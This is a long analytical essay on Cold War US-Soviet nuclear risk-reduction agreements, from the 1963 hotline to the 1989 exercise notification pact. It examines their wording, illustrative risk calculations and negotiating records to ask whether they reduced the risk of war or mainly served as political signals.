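# Did Cold War Nuclear Risk-Reduction Agreements Reduce Risk, or Mainly Serve Political Signaling?

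## What the agreements required and what is disputed about them

Between 1963 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements intended to keep an accident, a misread signal or a local crisis from growing into nuclear war. The agreements set up channels for messages, required each government to give the other certain kinds of notice, and in one case required the two to consult when nuclear war threatened. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. These are promises to share information or behave predictably. They leave both sides' forces unchanged and can reduce risk only by changing what each government believes the other is doing.

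Leaders in Washington and Moscow presented the agreements as protection against war by mistake. Skeptics answer that they were easy to sign and appealing to announce, but that the obligations they imposed were too loose to matter in the hours when a war might start. Much of this dispute is about wording. Depending on how an agreement's terms are read, a government that kept silent after an alarm may have broken its promise or may never have made one that covered the case.

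### How a war could start by mistake

The fear behind the agreements was inadvertent war, a war that neither government intended. Long-range missiles made this fear acute. Commanders can recall a bomber during the hours it takes to reach its target, but they cannot recall a missile. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may arrive in far less. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of missile-launch notices, that this loss of decision time raised the risk of rapid, unplanned escalation.

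Both countries built early-warning systems to make use of the minutes that remained. Satellites look for the heat of a launch, radars track approaching objects, and officers judge whether the signal is real before they pass it to their leaders. A leader who waits for certainty may lose the missiles and command posts needed for a reply, but acting sooner may start a war over a false alarm caused by a technical fault, a human error or a harmless object.

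Nuclear war could also start in other ways. The official history that accompanies the 1971 treaty in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* mentions "technical malfunction or human failure, a misinterpreted incident or unauthorized action". A weapon might explode by accident at its own base and look like the start of an attack. Officers might mistake a test missile for an attack in the first minutes of its flight. One side might think an exercise was cover for an attack, put its forces on alert, and frighten the other into doing the same. In most of these cases, one government has reassuring information that the other lacks, and the agreements were largely attempts to share that information in time.

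### The agreements in order

The hotline agreement came first. On 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in Geneva to set up a direct teleprinter link between their leaders "for use in time of emergency". The Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (2021), a copy of the text with an official history, describes a wire route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a reserve radio circuit through Tangier. The agreement requires each government to keep the line working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but it does not require either government to send messages.

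The Accidents Measures Agreement followed on 30 September 1971, with rules on safeguards against accidental nuclear war and on notice of certain incidents and launches. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 governs how the two navies behave near each other. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its provisions include safe distances for surveillance ships and a ban on simulated attacks against the other side's vessels. The two navies also review how the agreement is working every year. On 22 June 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement, pledging restraint and urgent consultation.

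The next new agreement of this kind took effect fourteen years later. On 15 September 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs), a pair of message centers in Washington and Moscow that opened on 1 April 1988. They signed the launch notification agreement in Moscow on 31 May 1988. It requires a day's notice of every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The last agreement, dated 23 September 1989, requires two weeks' notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise each calendar year, starting in 1990.

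These agreements remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* listed the hotline and the agreements of 1971, 1972, 1987 and 1989 as in force in January 2020, and the 1973 agreement as of unlimited duration. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. According to Alberque and colleagues, the 1988 and 1989 agreements do not depend on New START and remain in force. Neither side has accused the other of ceasing to comply, and from this they infer that both still do. This is weak evidence, because most compliance information is confidential.

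### The 1971 text, article by article

The Accidents Measures Agreement has nine short articles, and their qualifying clauses largely determine what they require. Article 1 commits each government to maintain and improve its own arrangements for preventing the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but only "as it deems necessary", so neither could accuse the other of a breach merely for having weak locks on its warheads.

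Article 2 requires the governments to notify each other of an accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident only if it both involves "a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon" and "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". For example, a government whose bomber crashed on home soil with nuclear weapons aboard would not have to give notice if engineers were confident that the weapons could not go off, or if nobody in the other capital would take an explosion for an attack. On the plain wording, a government that observed an unexplained nuclear explosion would have to give notice even if the weapon was not its own. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless, or destroy it without damage.

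Article 3 comes closest to covering false alarms. It requires notice when missile warning systems detect "unidentified objects", or when there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, again on the condition that the event "could create a risk" of nuclear war between the two countries. If a computer fault fills a warning screen with missiles that do not exist, a lawyer could argue that the article never applied because there was no object to detect. If a satellite reports a launch and officers need ten minutes to establish that the cause was harmless, the duty arguably exists only during those ten minutes, when the officers are busy with other tasks. Afterwards, they have identified the object and the risk has passed.

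The stricter reading also has support. Most people would describe a screen full of missiles that nobody can account for as showing unidentified objects, and an alarm serious enough to send crews to their bombers plainly could create a risk. The text contains no definition that would settle the matter, so a government that kept quiet about an alarm can defend itself with a plausible reading of Article 3, while a critic can call its silence a breach.

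Article 4 is firmer because it does not depend on anyone's estimate of danger. It requires each side to give advance notice of any planned missile launch that will go "beyond its national territory in the direction of the other Party". A government need not announce a test missile of any size that lands inside its own borders, or one fired across an ocean away from the other side.

Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each government undertakes to act so that the other is less likely to misread its actions. Each "may" also inform the other or ask it for information when "in its view" doing so is warranted to avert war. Nothing obliges the other government to answer such a request.

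Under Article 6, urgent messages go mainly over the hotline, while for other messages each side may choose any channel "at their own discretion". Hotline messages go to the head of government, so an official who wants to report an odd radar track has to be ready to put it in front of the leader of the other superpower. That suits a grave emergency, but most alarms begin as something smaller, which officials have a reason to hesitate over reporting this way.

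### The consultation duty of 1973

In Article I of the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement, the two governments agree that removing the danger of nuclear war is "an objective of their policies". In Article II they agree to "proceed from the premise that" each will refrain from the threat or use of force against the other, its allies and third countries, "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security". This wording is weaker than a promise to refrain, and the last phrase leaves room to argue that a particular use of force did not endanger peace and security. The agreement also contains no list of incidents and sets up no communication channel.

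The definite duty is in Article IV. In the official text, which appears in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1974), consultation becomes obligatory in three situations:

- relations between the two powers "appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict";
- relations between one of them and another country appear to involve that risk;
- a quarrel among third countries appears to carry a risk of nuclear war that would draw in the United States or the Soviet Union.

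Under Article IV, if there appears to be a risk of nuclear conflict, the two governments "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert it. But the article does not specify who must perceive the risk. If one government sees a nuclear danger and the other sees an ordinary crisis, each can claim to have complied. The article also does not define consultation, so a single exchange of letters might be enough. It does not prohibit a government from moving its forces or raising their alert level before it consults.

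Article VI then protects most of what a government might want to do in such a crisis. Nothing in the agreement affects the right of individual or collective self-defense under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, or "the obligations undertaken by either Party towards its allies". Clauses like these are common in treaties, and a country with allies could hardly have signed without them. But their effect here is large, because the crises most likely to bring the superpowers close to war were quarrels over allies and clients, and either government could describe almost any military step in such a quarrel as defense of itself or of an ally or client. American officials made only modest claims for the text. The history attached to the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* describes it as "a preliminary step" that depended on an attitude of cooperation.

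### What the later agreements tightened

The agreements of 1987 to 1989 rely less on judgment and more on timetables. The NRRCs at first exchanged documents by fax over satellite circuits, separately from the hotline. Friedersdorf (1988), in *Letter dated 8 March 1988 addressed to the President of the Conference*, submitted the full text of the NRRC agreement to the Conference on Disarmament, the multilateral negotiating body in Geneva. The agreement's first protocol requires only two kinds of notice to pass through the centers, those of missile launches under Article 4 of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement and those of missile launches under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The centers therefore began with no requirement to carry notices of nuclear accidents or unidentified objects under Articles 2 and 3 of the 1971 agreement, although these are the events that most resemble the start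 of an accidental war.

The protocol also permits each government, "at its own discretion", to send other communications as a display of good will. No treaty requires these messages, and they could in principle concern anything. One would need the traffic records to know how often either side sent them. The centers' main job is to carry the notices that arms control treaties and similar agreements require, and the official history in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* rules out a role for them in managing crises.

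Since 1988, the launch notification agreement has required each side to announce the date, launch area and impact area of every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), whatever its direction. This closed the geographical gap in the 1971 agreement. It also improved on the notices to airmen and mariners that the Incidents at Sea Agreement requires. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* explains that those notices close off an area of sea or air without having to identify the hazard as a missile.

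The notices can still be imprecise. Each is valid for four days, and a government need not tell the other if it cancels the launch or postpones it within that time. For a submarine launch, it need only name a sea, a bay or a quadrant of an ocean. The notifying side also decides how large an impact area to declare. An officer at a warning station might therefore know only that one missile will be launched from somewhere in a quarter of the Atlantic within four days. That is probably enough to explain a single launch, but it would be less reassuring if several missiles were launched at once. Alberque and colleagues raise a related worry that the 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan might let a country disguise a surprise attack as a test, because it allows several launches in one window.

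The 1989 agreement is narrower still. The U.S. Defense Department's text of the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* requires a government that holds several large bomber exercises in a year to announce only one of them. It does not require notice of exercises without heavy bombers, including those in which headquarters staff rehearse the release of nuclear weapons.

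### Who decides, by when, and who checks

| Duty | Who judges that it applies | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report a nuclear accident or a warning-system alarm (1971) | The government that has the accident or the alarm | "Immediately", with no number of hours |
| Announce a missile launch toward the other side (1971) | The launching government, from the planned flight path | "In advance", with no number of hours |
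| Consult when nuclear war threatens (1973) | Left open | "Immediately", with no number of hours |
| Announce any ICBM or SLBM launch (1988) | Nobody; every launch counts | At least 24 hours before |
| Announce a bomber exercise (1989) | The government that holds it, which picks one a year | At least 14 days before |

None of the agreements in the table provides for inspections or penalties. A government with a complaint can ask for consultations, but under the 1971, 1988 and 1989 texts these take place only "as mutually agreed". The 1987, 1988 and 1989 agreements allow either side to leave on twelve months' notice, while those of 1971 and 1973 have no exit clause. This difference is mostly formal because the agreements contain so little to enforce.

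The duties differ considerably, however, in how easily the other side could catch a breach. American and Soviet warning systems were built to detect launches, so a government that fired a long-range missile without notice was likely to be caught. But the other side may never learn of a false alarm inside a command post unless the press reports it. The firm deadlines therefore apply to events that each side could already see, while reporting of the events that would be most useful to hear about depends on a government's willingness to disclose its own failures to its main adversary.

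### Two readings

The first reading is that the agreements were meant to do what governments said they would. The Kennedy White House (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" and a first move against war by accident or miscalculation. Twenty-four years later, Ronald Reagan described the NRRCs in much the same way, as "another practical step" against conflict that might result from accident, miscalculation or misunderstanding (Reagan Library, 1987). On this view, the agreements' modesty is a strength. Alberque and colleagues argue that broad and intrusive schemes tended to fail, while narrow, clearly defined launch notices between two countries lasted. Their evidence shows that governments kept finding the notices worth sending, but not how many misreadings the notices prevented, which is much harder to establish.

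The second reading is that the agreements served mainly as political signaling, meaning a message to rivals, allies or voters that is separate from what the duties achieve. The circumstances of the signings lend this some support. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was one of nearly a dozen that the two sides signed at the 1972 summit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The American Presidency Project's transcript of the NRRC ceremony (1987) records Shevardnadze remarking that such events had been rare of late and that 1987 was turning out "relatively fruitful", while Reagan looked ahead to "even more historic agreements". Both men were talking more about the relationship between their countries than about the centers' fax machines. Wikipedia's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, as doubting that the 1973 agreement had been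 "worth the effort". The entry also claims more broadly that the agreement had little impact. An encyclopedia is weak authority for that claim, but the loose wording of Article IV makes it plausible.

The launch notification agreement had both ceremonial and practical value. The United States proposed a separate agreement only in May 1988. According to the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviet side accepted the idea on a Sunday, and the ministers signed the agreement that Tuesday, during the Moscow summit. The summit explains the date, since both governments seem to have wanted something to sign there. But Reagan had proposed notice of all such launches in 1982, and negotiators had already worked similar rules into the draft of a larger arms treaty, which is why the two sides' texts matched so closely. The timing also has little bearing on whether a day's warning of a missile test is useful.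 Russia says it kept giving that warning after it stopped carrying out New START in 2023, when the two countries no longer had friendly relations to display.

A signal may also affect the risk of war directly. A Soviet leader who believed that Washington wanted better relations would have had one more reason to doubt a warning of a large missile attack. Critics feared that such agreements would lull the public into neglecting its defenses.

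## How a notification agreement could lower the risk of war, and what would show it

Suppose a fault makes screens at an American command post show incoming missiles, and Soviet observers see American bomber crews run to their aircraft. A notification agreement can help calm the Soviet leadership only if someone in the United States recognizes the fault, someone with authority decides to tell the Soviet side, and the message reaches the Soviet officials who are deciding how to respond before they have made up their minds. Those officials must also believe it.

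### The causal chain

*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, a history of the two centers by Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), describes the part of this chain that begins when a message arrives. Someone must quickly pick it up and pass it to the responsible agencies. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that whether the message then lowers the risk depends on who reads it and how those readers react. Under an agreement about accidents, the government that has the accident must first notice it and choose to admit it.

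Risk analysts use an event tree to estimate the probability of such a chain. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that Congress ordered, explains the method. The analyst starts from one event, such as an alarm that suggests an incoming missile, and works through what might follow, giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. The probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

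| What has to happen | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| The owner detects the event and sees the danger | 0.9 |
| The owner decides to tell the other side | 0.5 |
| The message arrives in time | 0.4 |
| It reaches the person who is deciding | 0.8 |
| That person believes it and acts on it | 0.5 |

If a message that completes the chain removes all the danger from its event, the share of the risk that the agreement removes is the product of the five chances:

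0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.072

The agreement would therefore remove about 7% of the risk from such events, although no single step looks hopeless. Improving the weakest steps helps most. If the chance of reaching the right person rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the reduction would rise only to about 8%. But if the owner told the other side nine times in ten, and nine in ten of those messages arrived in time, it would rise to about 29%. The launch notification agreement addresses these two steps by making notice compulsory and setting a deadline, but no agreement can require notice before an accident.

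A notification can also get lost inside the receiving government. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount that in 1995 Norway notified the Russian foreign ministry of a research rocket launch, but the notice never reached the officers who staffed the warning system.

The 7% figure assumes that no reassuring message would have arrived without the agreement, but the two governments already had ambassadors and the hotline. Suppose that without the agreement the owner would still have told the other side in 30% of cases, and that 20% of those messages would have arrived in time. With the other chances unchanged, existing channels would have removed about 2% of the risk, which leaves about 5% as the agreement's own contribution.

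The calculation also treats all events as equally dangerous. When relations are calm, a government is more likely to admit a mistake and its rival is more likely to believe it, but the mistake is also least likely to lead to war. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021) that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk of nuclear war since 1955, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. If the risk is even roughly that concentrated, an agreement that works well in calm periods but fails in crises leaves most of it in place.

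The agreements also do not address many of the ways a nuclear war could start. The National Academies list seven classes of scenario: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic (in which a third party draws the powers in), accidental, unauthorized and misinformed. Notices of accidents and launches mainly address the last three. If those three made up half of the total risk, reducing them by 7% would lower the total by 3.5%.

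A message can also do harm. A government could send false reassurance to cover an attack, and an honest report of a lost weapon could alarm a leader who would otherwise not have known about it. A full calculation of an agreement's benefit would subtract such cases.

### Why years without nuclear war prove little

The National Academies define the effectiveness of a safety measure as the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. The United States and the Soviet Union had the Accidents Measures Agreement from 1971, so nobody can observe the same decades without it. Any claim that it worked therefore rests on a judgment about what would have happened otherwise.

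The absence of nuclear war is very weak evidence about what would have happened without an agreement. Suppose dangerous events come at random, on average once every five years, and each carries a 1% chance of war. Over twenty years the expected number of wars is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, and the standard formula for rare random events gives the probability of no war as e^(−0.04), or 0.961. An agreement that removes 7.2% of this risk lowers the expected number to about 0.037 and raises the probability of no war to 0.964. Even an agreement that removes 29% raises it only to 0.972.

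Twenty years of peace are therefore almost equally likely whether the agreement works or not. If an observer began by thinking the agreement was equally likely to be useless or to remove 7.2% of the risk, twenty years of peace would raise the chance they gave it of working from 50% to only 50.07%. At these rates, peace would have to last about 4,800 years before they thought the agreement twice as likely to work as not.

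The same difficulty affects estimates of the total risk. Hellman compares each of the sixty-six years from 1955 to a toss of a weighted coin that has always landed on the peaceful side. If the risk of nuclear war were 5% a year, the probability of sixty-six peaceful years would be only about 0.03, so the record counts against a risk that high. But the probability is about 0.52 if the risk is 1% a year and 0.94 if it is 0.1%. Even a tenfold change in risk, from 1% to 0.1%, would therefore be hard to detect from the record of peace, and it is far larger than anyone could expect from a notification agreement.

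Comparing the years before and after a signing cannot by itself show whether an agreement lowered the risk of war. Governments tend to sign agreements when their relations are improving, and better relations lower the risk on their own. If alarms became less dangerous after 1987, the new message centers might have helped, but so might the thaw in relations that made them possible. The National Academies note that nuclear policies and nuclear risks change together, and that experts disagree even on whether more weapons or missile defenses raise or lower the danger.

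### Learning from events that stopped short of war

With no wars to count, analysts can study events that completed some of the steps toward one. Hellman illustrates this with the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crash until July 2000. Its tires had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of tires on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. The crash began the same way, with a burst tire and a ruptured tank, and then the fuel caught fire. An analyst who had studied the earlier tire failures could have seen the danger before the crash.

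Hellman applies the same reasoning to nuclear war, with much weaker data. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman considers a 25% chance of use reasonable, because one of the two officers wanted to fire. That is a very small sample, and the reports are uncertain. Scouras (2021) points out in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that the episode became public only in 2002, and he presumes that other close calls remain unknown.

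Hellman estimates the overall risk at roughly 1% a year. He starts from two values he thinks are plainly wrong, 1% a day and one in a million a year, and moves each toward the other by factors of ten until he reaches a range he cannot easily rule out. The National Academies call the approach intuitive and say it deserves further study but "has not yet been widely tested". The earlier illustrative figures, one dangerous event every five years with a 1% chance of war, imply a risk of 0.2% a year from such events alone. That is compatible with Hellman's total, but both figures are guesses.

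The National Academies committee did not estimate the probability of nuclear war. It concluded that there is little direct evidence for such an estimate and that analysts often have only expert opinion. Past near misses can help, but the committee warned that the records are incomplete and that the systems involved may have changed since. It saw more promise in narrower questions, and suggested that decision makers may learn more from comparisons of relative risk than from an absolute figure.

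A narrower way to assess notification agreements is to ask how well each step worked, from sending a notice to using it in a decision. Records can show whether a government sent a notice, how long it took to arrive and who read it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov similarly propose measuring how quickly NRRC staff translate routine messages and pass them to other agencies. They argue that the centers have been effective against misunderstandings, but concede that message counts do not show a lower risk and that there is little public evidence of causation. Whether a notice changed a decision is the hardest step to document, because a historian would need papers or testimony from the people who made the decision.

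### When silence is evidence

A failure to send notices can be much stronger evidence about whether an agreement works than an absence of war, because a working agreement should produce far more notices than one that is only a political signal. Suppose a working agreement leads to a notice in half of the events that qualify, and a purely political one in 5% of them. If four qualifying events occur, the probability that none leads to a notice is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, under the working agreement and 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, under the political one.

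Silence is thus about thirteen times as likely if the agreement is only a signal as it is if the agreement works. An observer who began with even odds would now put the chance that it works at 7%. This way of revising a belief is called Bayesian updating. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the National Academies' follow-up to the 2023 study, recommends it for warnings that may be false or may fail to appear, and the same logic applies to notices.

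The result depends heavily on whether all four events required a notice, and the wording of the 1971 agreement often leaves that open to dispute. If only one of them did, the chance that the agreement works falls from 50% to about 34%, which is weak evidence against it.

Secrecy has a similar effect. If half of all notices remain in closed files, four events without a known notice would leave about a 26% chance that the agreement works. This matters especially for the hotline and private diplomatic messages, which governments have reasons not to publish.

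The list of events is skewed toward alarms that frightened enough people to leave records or reach the press. If an early explanation stopped a worry from becoming a crisis, the event may not be on the list, and the evidence would then omit the agreement's best results. A skeptic can fairly reply that one could use this argument to explain away any lack of evidence. It is persuasive only if there is some trace of the early explanations, such as a log entry or an official's recollection.

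The arithmetic also holds only if each silence was a separate choice. If officials decided once never to report computer faults, four silent events reflect that one decision and are weaker evidence than four independent choices would be. A document recording that decision, however, would be stronger evidence than the number of silent events.

### Cheap and costly signals

An agreement that produces no useful notices might still lower the risk of war by changing what each side believes about the other. A signal is informative to the extent that governments with different intentions would behave differently. If sending a signal takes little money or risk, a government planning an attack can send it as easily as one that wants peace, so a signal is more informative when the hostile government would usually find it too expensive or too risky to send.

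Suppose Soviet leaders think there is a 10% chance that Washington is planning a first strike. They believe that a peaceful American government would sign a loosely worded agreement 95 times in 100, and that a hostile one would sign it 90 times in 100 to look peaceful. An American signature would then lower their estimate only to about 9.5%. If the agreement required something that a hostile government would accept only 20 times in 100, such as inspectors at its missile bases, and a peaceful government were still as likely to sign, a signature would lower the estimate to about 2%.

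By this measure, signing the notification agreements was a fairly weak signal, since they limited no weapons and provided for no inspections. Carrying them out could require a government to give up more. A bare statement that an explosion was an accident is weak evidence, because an attacker would make the same claim. Details that the other side can check, such as where the weapon was and what went wrong, are harder to fake, but armed forces most want to keep those details secret. Whether the receiver believes a notice therefore depends partly on how much secret information the weapon's owner is willing to disclose.

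Signals that are easy to send can still work when both sides want the same outcome. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have no reason to deceive each other about which side they will take. Similarly, a government that is only testing a missile wants its rival to know that, and the rival wants to know it too. A simple notice is enough if the rival already thinks an attack is unlikely, but it is much less reassuring when suspicion is high.

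A belief in shared interest can also affect how officers read an alarm. Suppose a Soviet officer puts the chance of an American attack on a given night at one in 1,000. His sensors report an attack 95% of the time when there is one and 1% of the time when there is none. If they report one, he should put the chance of a real attack at about 9%. If better relations had lowered his starting estimate to one in 4,000, the chance after the same alarm would be about 2%, and he would have more reason to wait even if nobody had sent him a message.

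So an agreement could be a political signal and also reduce risk, at least when the signal was between the two rivals. But the signal had to be believable to reduce risk, and signing an agreement that required little sacrifice may not have persuaded a suspicious leadership. Signals to voters or allies are less directly connected to the risk of war.

### What to look for in archives, crises and message traffic

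Historians are likely to find mixed motives in the archives. In the 2018 article *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer argues that successful arms agreements have usually served several aims at once, and that governments may negotiate to gain an advantage as well as to cooperate. A memo about a summit's publicity therefore does not rule out that leaders were also seriously concerned about accidents. Motives also do not determine results, since an agreement that leaders signed for show might later prove useful to their officers.

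If protection was the main aim, the negotiating records should show officials working through practical cases to decide which events count, how fast a message must travel and who will receive it. Instructions to duty officers and tests of the procedures should follow the signing. If signaling was the main aim, we would expect more attention to the date of the ceremony and the reactions of allies, little resistance to vague wording, and few orders afterward. Maurer also points out that Soviet documents are scarce. This makes it especially hard to learn whether American messages reached decision-makers in Moscow and whether those officials believed them.

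If a notification agreement worked, governments in a crisis would explain unusual military moves early and consult before raising the alert level of their forces, and officials would refer to the agreement when deciding what to do. If the agreement was mainly a political signal, governments would more often act first and mention the agreement later, perhaps only to accuse the other side of a breach. The signal itself could also make war less likely, in which case leaders would cite their understanding with the other side as a reason to doubt a threatening report.

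A steady flow of scheduled launch notices is compatible with an agreement that reduced risk or one that was mainly a political signal, because such notices are easy to send. Messages about accidents and false alarms are better evidence. If the agreement works, governments should send at least some of these, including an occasional ad hoc message that no treaty requires, and the messages should arrive while the other government can still use them. If the agreement was mainly a signal, there should be almost no such messages, however many launch notices pass through the same channel.

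## What the negotiating records show about motives

Historians have much better evidence of American motives for the agreements of 1971, 1973 and 1987 than of Soviet ones, because most of the open records are American. Those records give Soviet diplomats' statements as American note-takers wrote them down, and the diplomats were usually trying to win support for a proposal. Soviet memoirs and interviews came later, from people with reputations to protect. The best evidence of Soviet motives is often which clauses Soviet negotiators asked for and which they gave up without resisting.

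### 1971: accidents, "provocative attacks" and China

The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969. SALT's main purpose was to limit long-range missiles and the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems that might shoot them down. According to the State Department's history of the agreement, the delegations assigned accidents and the hotline to two special working groups. The subject took up little of Washington's attention. Of the more than 340 items in the department's published SALT records, its *Index* lists only 19 under accidental or unauthorized attack.

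Those 19 include two presidential directives on the delegation's position, so the formal instructions did cover accidents. American officials also connected accidents with launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles before the enemy's reported attack has landed. A government paper from the National Security Archive (1973) recounts an exchange about this practice at the talks in May 1970. The Americans considered it "highly desirable" that neither side should feel compelled to rely on it. A false alarm is most dangerous to a government with that policy, so at this level the concern with accidents looks real.

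Washington was wary of going much further. Officials told the American delegation to reword a statement by its chief, Gerard Smith, before he made it on 12 May 1970, and to avoid any "implication of possible establishment of joint systems" against accidental or unauthorized launches. On 15 May his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semyonov, told the meeting that one of his own statements had nothing to do with accidental, unauthorized or "provocative" launches.

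That last word raised a different problem. Unlike an accident, a provocative attack would be a deliberate act by a third country, which might hope to start a war between the superpowers. The safety argument for addressing this is sound. If a missile of unknown origin destroyed a Soviet city, Soviet leaders might blame the United States, and an agreed way for Washington to explain that the missile was not American could prevent a war. But this would require only communication between the two governments.

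The Soviet proposal called for joint action, not only talks. In *Preventing Nuclear War*, the journalist Robert Kleiman (1973) quotes John Newhouse, whose book on SALT had appeared that spring. According to Newhouse, the Soviet side raised the matter informally early in the talks and made a formal proposal on 10 July 1970. If the superpowers learned that another country was planning a provocative act, they would take joint steps to prevent it, or retaliate together if they were too late. Newhouse thought this amounted to "a Superpower alliance against other nuclear powers".

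American officials thought the target was China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their common border in 1969. That September, Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist whom many believed to have ties to the secret police, reported that Soviet generals were debating nuclear retaliation if the clashes continued. The State Department's index lists "provocative attacks" under China and cites three memoranda by National Security Council staff. Nixon also had China in mind. He wrote "very significant! China. Phase II" on a memorandum Kissinger sent him on 15 June 1970, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

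However, Nixon wrote this beside a sentence about ABM defenses against third countries, not joint retaliation. The idea that China was the target is still a Western inference, though a strong one. Newhouse reports that the Soviets would never explain what might count as provocative, and the proposal he describes would have covered Britain and France too. His account also came from a Nixon administration leak and was published in May 1973, when the White House had its own reasons to remind allies of the Soviet quarrel with China.

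Kissinger discussed the proposal in July 1970 with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. According to his record of the talk, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he did not expect the technical means of notification about accidents to present "any undue problem". But he saw a problem in the political implications, because some of the cooperation that Moscow suggested would significantly change the international order that had developed since the Second World War.

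Dobrynin's reply is ambiguous. He said that the Soviet delegation in Vienna had written the offending clause, that he had had doubts about it himself, and that Moscow would drop it if Washington preferred. But according to Kissinger, he also indicated that "an agreement on provocative attack" mattered much more to Moscow politically than the wording of particular clauses. Kissinger may have been using "provocative attack" loosely, as a name for the whole accident agreement, in which case Dobrynin meant that Moscow wanted a signed agreement more than any particular duty in it. Dobrynin may also have meant the phrase literally, and so meant that Moscow wanted a common stand against a third country in whatever words Washington could accept.

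On either reading, Dobrynin was not pressing for better notification rules, but this is weaker evidence about Soviet motives than it looks. An ambassador who has an hour with the president's adviser will talk about politics, and experts were handling the procedures in Vienna. Conversations at this level therefore make almost any negotiation look more political than it was.

Washington's reasons for refusing joint action are clearer. Newhouse writes that it immediately rejected the idea and told the other NATO governments, in case they heard of it elsewhere and concluded that SALT was the start of a superpower "condominium", or joint rule over other countries. A pact against other nuclear powers would have been hard to explain to Britain and France. It would also have damaged American relations with China just as the two countries were beginning to talk again.

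Kissinger's own record is less blunt than Newhouse's version. He told Dobrynin that Nixon had read the Soviet paper "with the greatest care" and thought its political side was too important for SALT and belonged "at a higher level". Kissinger then tried to revive his earlier suggestion of a procedure for settling "fundamental issues" between the two governments, but Dobrynin evaded this and offered to discuss the Middle East. So the White House rejected the clause but tried to use Soviet interest in it to start a wider negotiation. This fits what Kissinger had reportedly told a visitor in April 1969, that if Vietnam, Berlin and the Middle East were out of the way, hardly any other dispute was likely to cause a nuclear confrontation. Someone with that view would look for safety in political settlements and consider message procedures a detail.

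In July 1970 Kissinger also opposed a partial accord. When Dobrynin asked why, Kissinger answered that limits on ABMs had to come together with limits on offensive missiles. Dobrynin said that the Soviet Union did not intend a first strike, and Kissinger replied that he knew no such thing. He added that it did not matter what he knew, only what "reasonable people could deduce from the weapons situation".

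Fourteen months later the two governments signed the accident agreement anyway, but they did not sign the weapons treaties until May 1972. The simplest explanation is that little in the agreement was still in dispute. Both men had expected the technical part to go smoothly, and none of the final text's nine articles obliges the parties to act together against anyone. Because the agreement limited no weapons, Washington also gave up little leverage over the rest of SALT by signing it early.

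The agreement soon proved politically useful. In October 1971, as White House staff prepared for questions about Nixon's planned summit in Moscow, one of them asked how to answer a charge that the trip was a cheap political stunt. Kissinger answered that Nixon had always made summits conditional on progress, and that there had been progress on SALT, Berlin and accidental war. The White House thus used the agreement to defend the summit, but this does not show that Nixon's officials negotiated it for that purpose.

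Preventing war and managing rivals may not have been clearly separate motives. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their dominance because both feared that such challenges could upset the balance between them and lead to war. On this view, a Soviet official's worry about China could also be a worry about nuclear war. The argument fits the Soviet proposal of 1970 well, but it fits the 1971 agreement less well because negotiators had by then removed the part about third countries.

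### 1973: from a ban on nuclear use to a duty to consult

On 12 May 1972, ten days before Nixon arrived for the summit, Dobrynin gave Kissinger a more ambitious Soviet proposal, a draft treaty on the non-use of nuclear weapons. It concerned the deliberate use of these weapons and had little to do with accidents. It also affected the most sensitive part of NATO's defense plans.

Soviet conventional forces in Europe were much larger than NATO's, so the alliance threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it could not stop an invasion by other means. If the United States had promised never to use nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, that threat would have lost most of its force. Kleiman reports that some American officials later defended the 1973 agreement as an alternative to Soviet proposals for a ban on first use.

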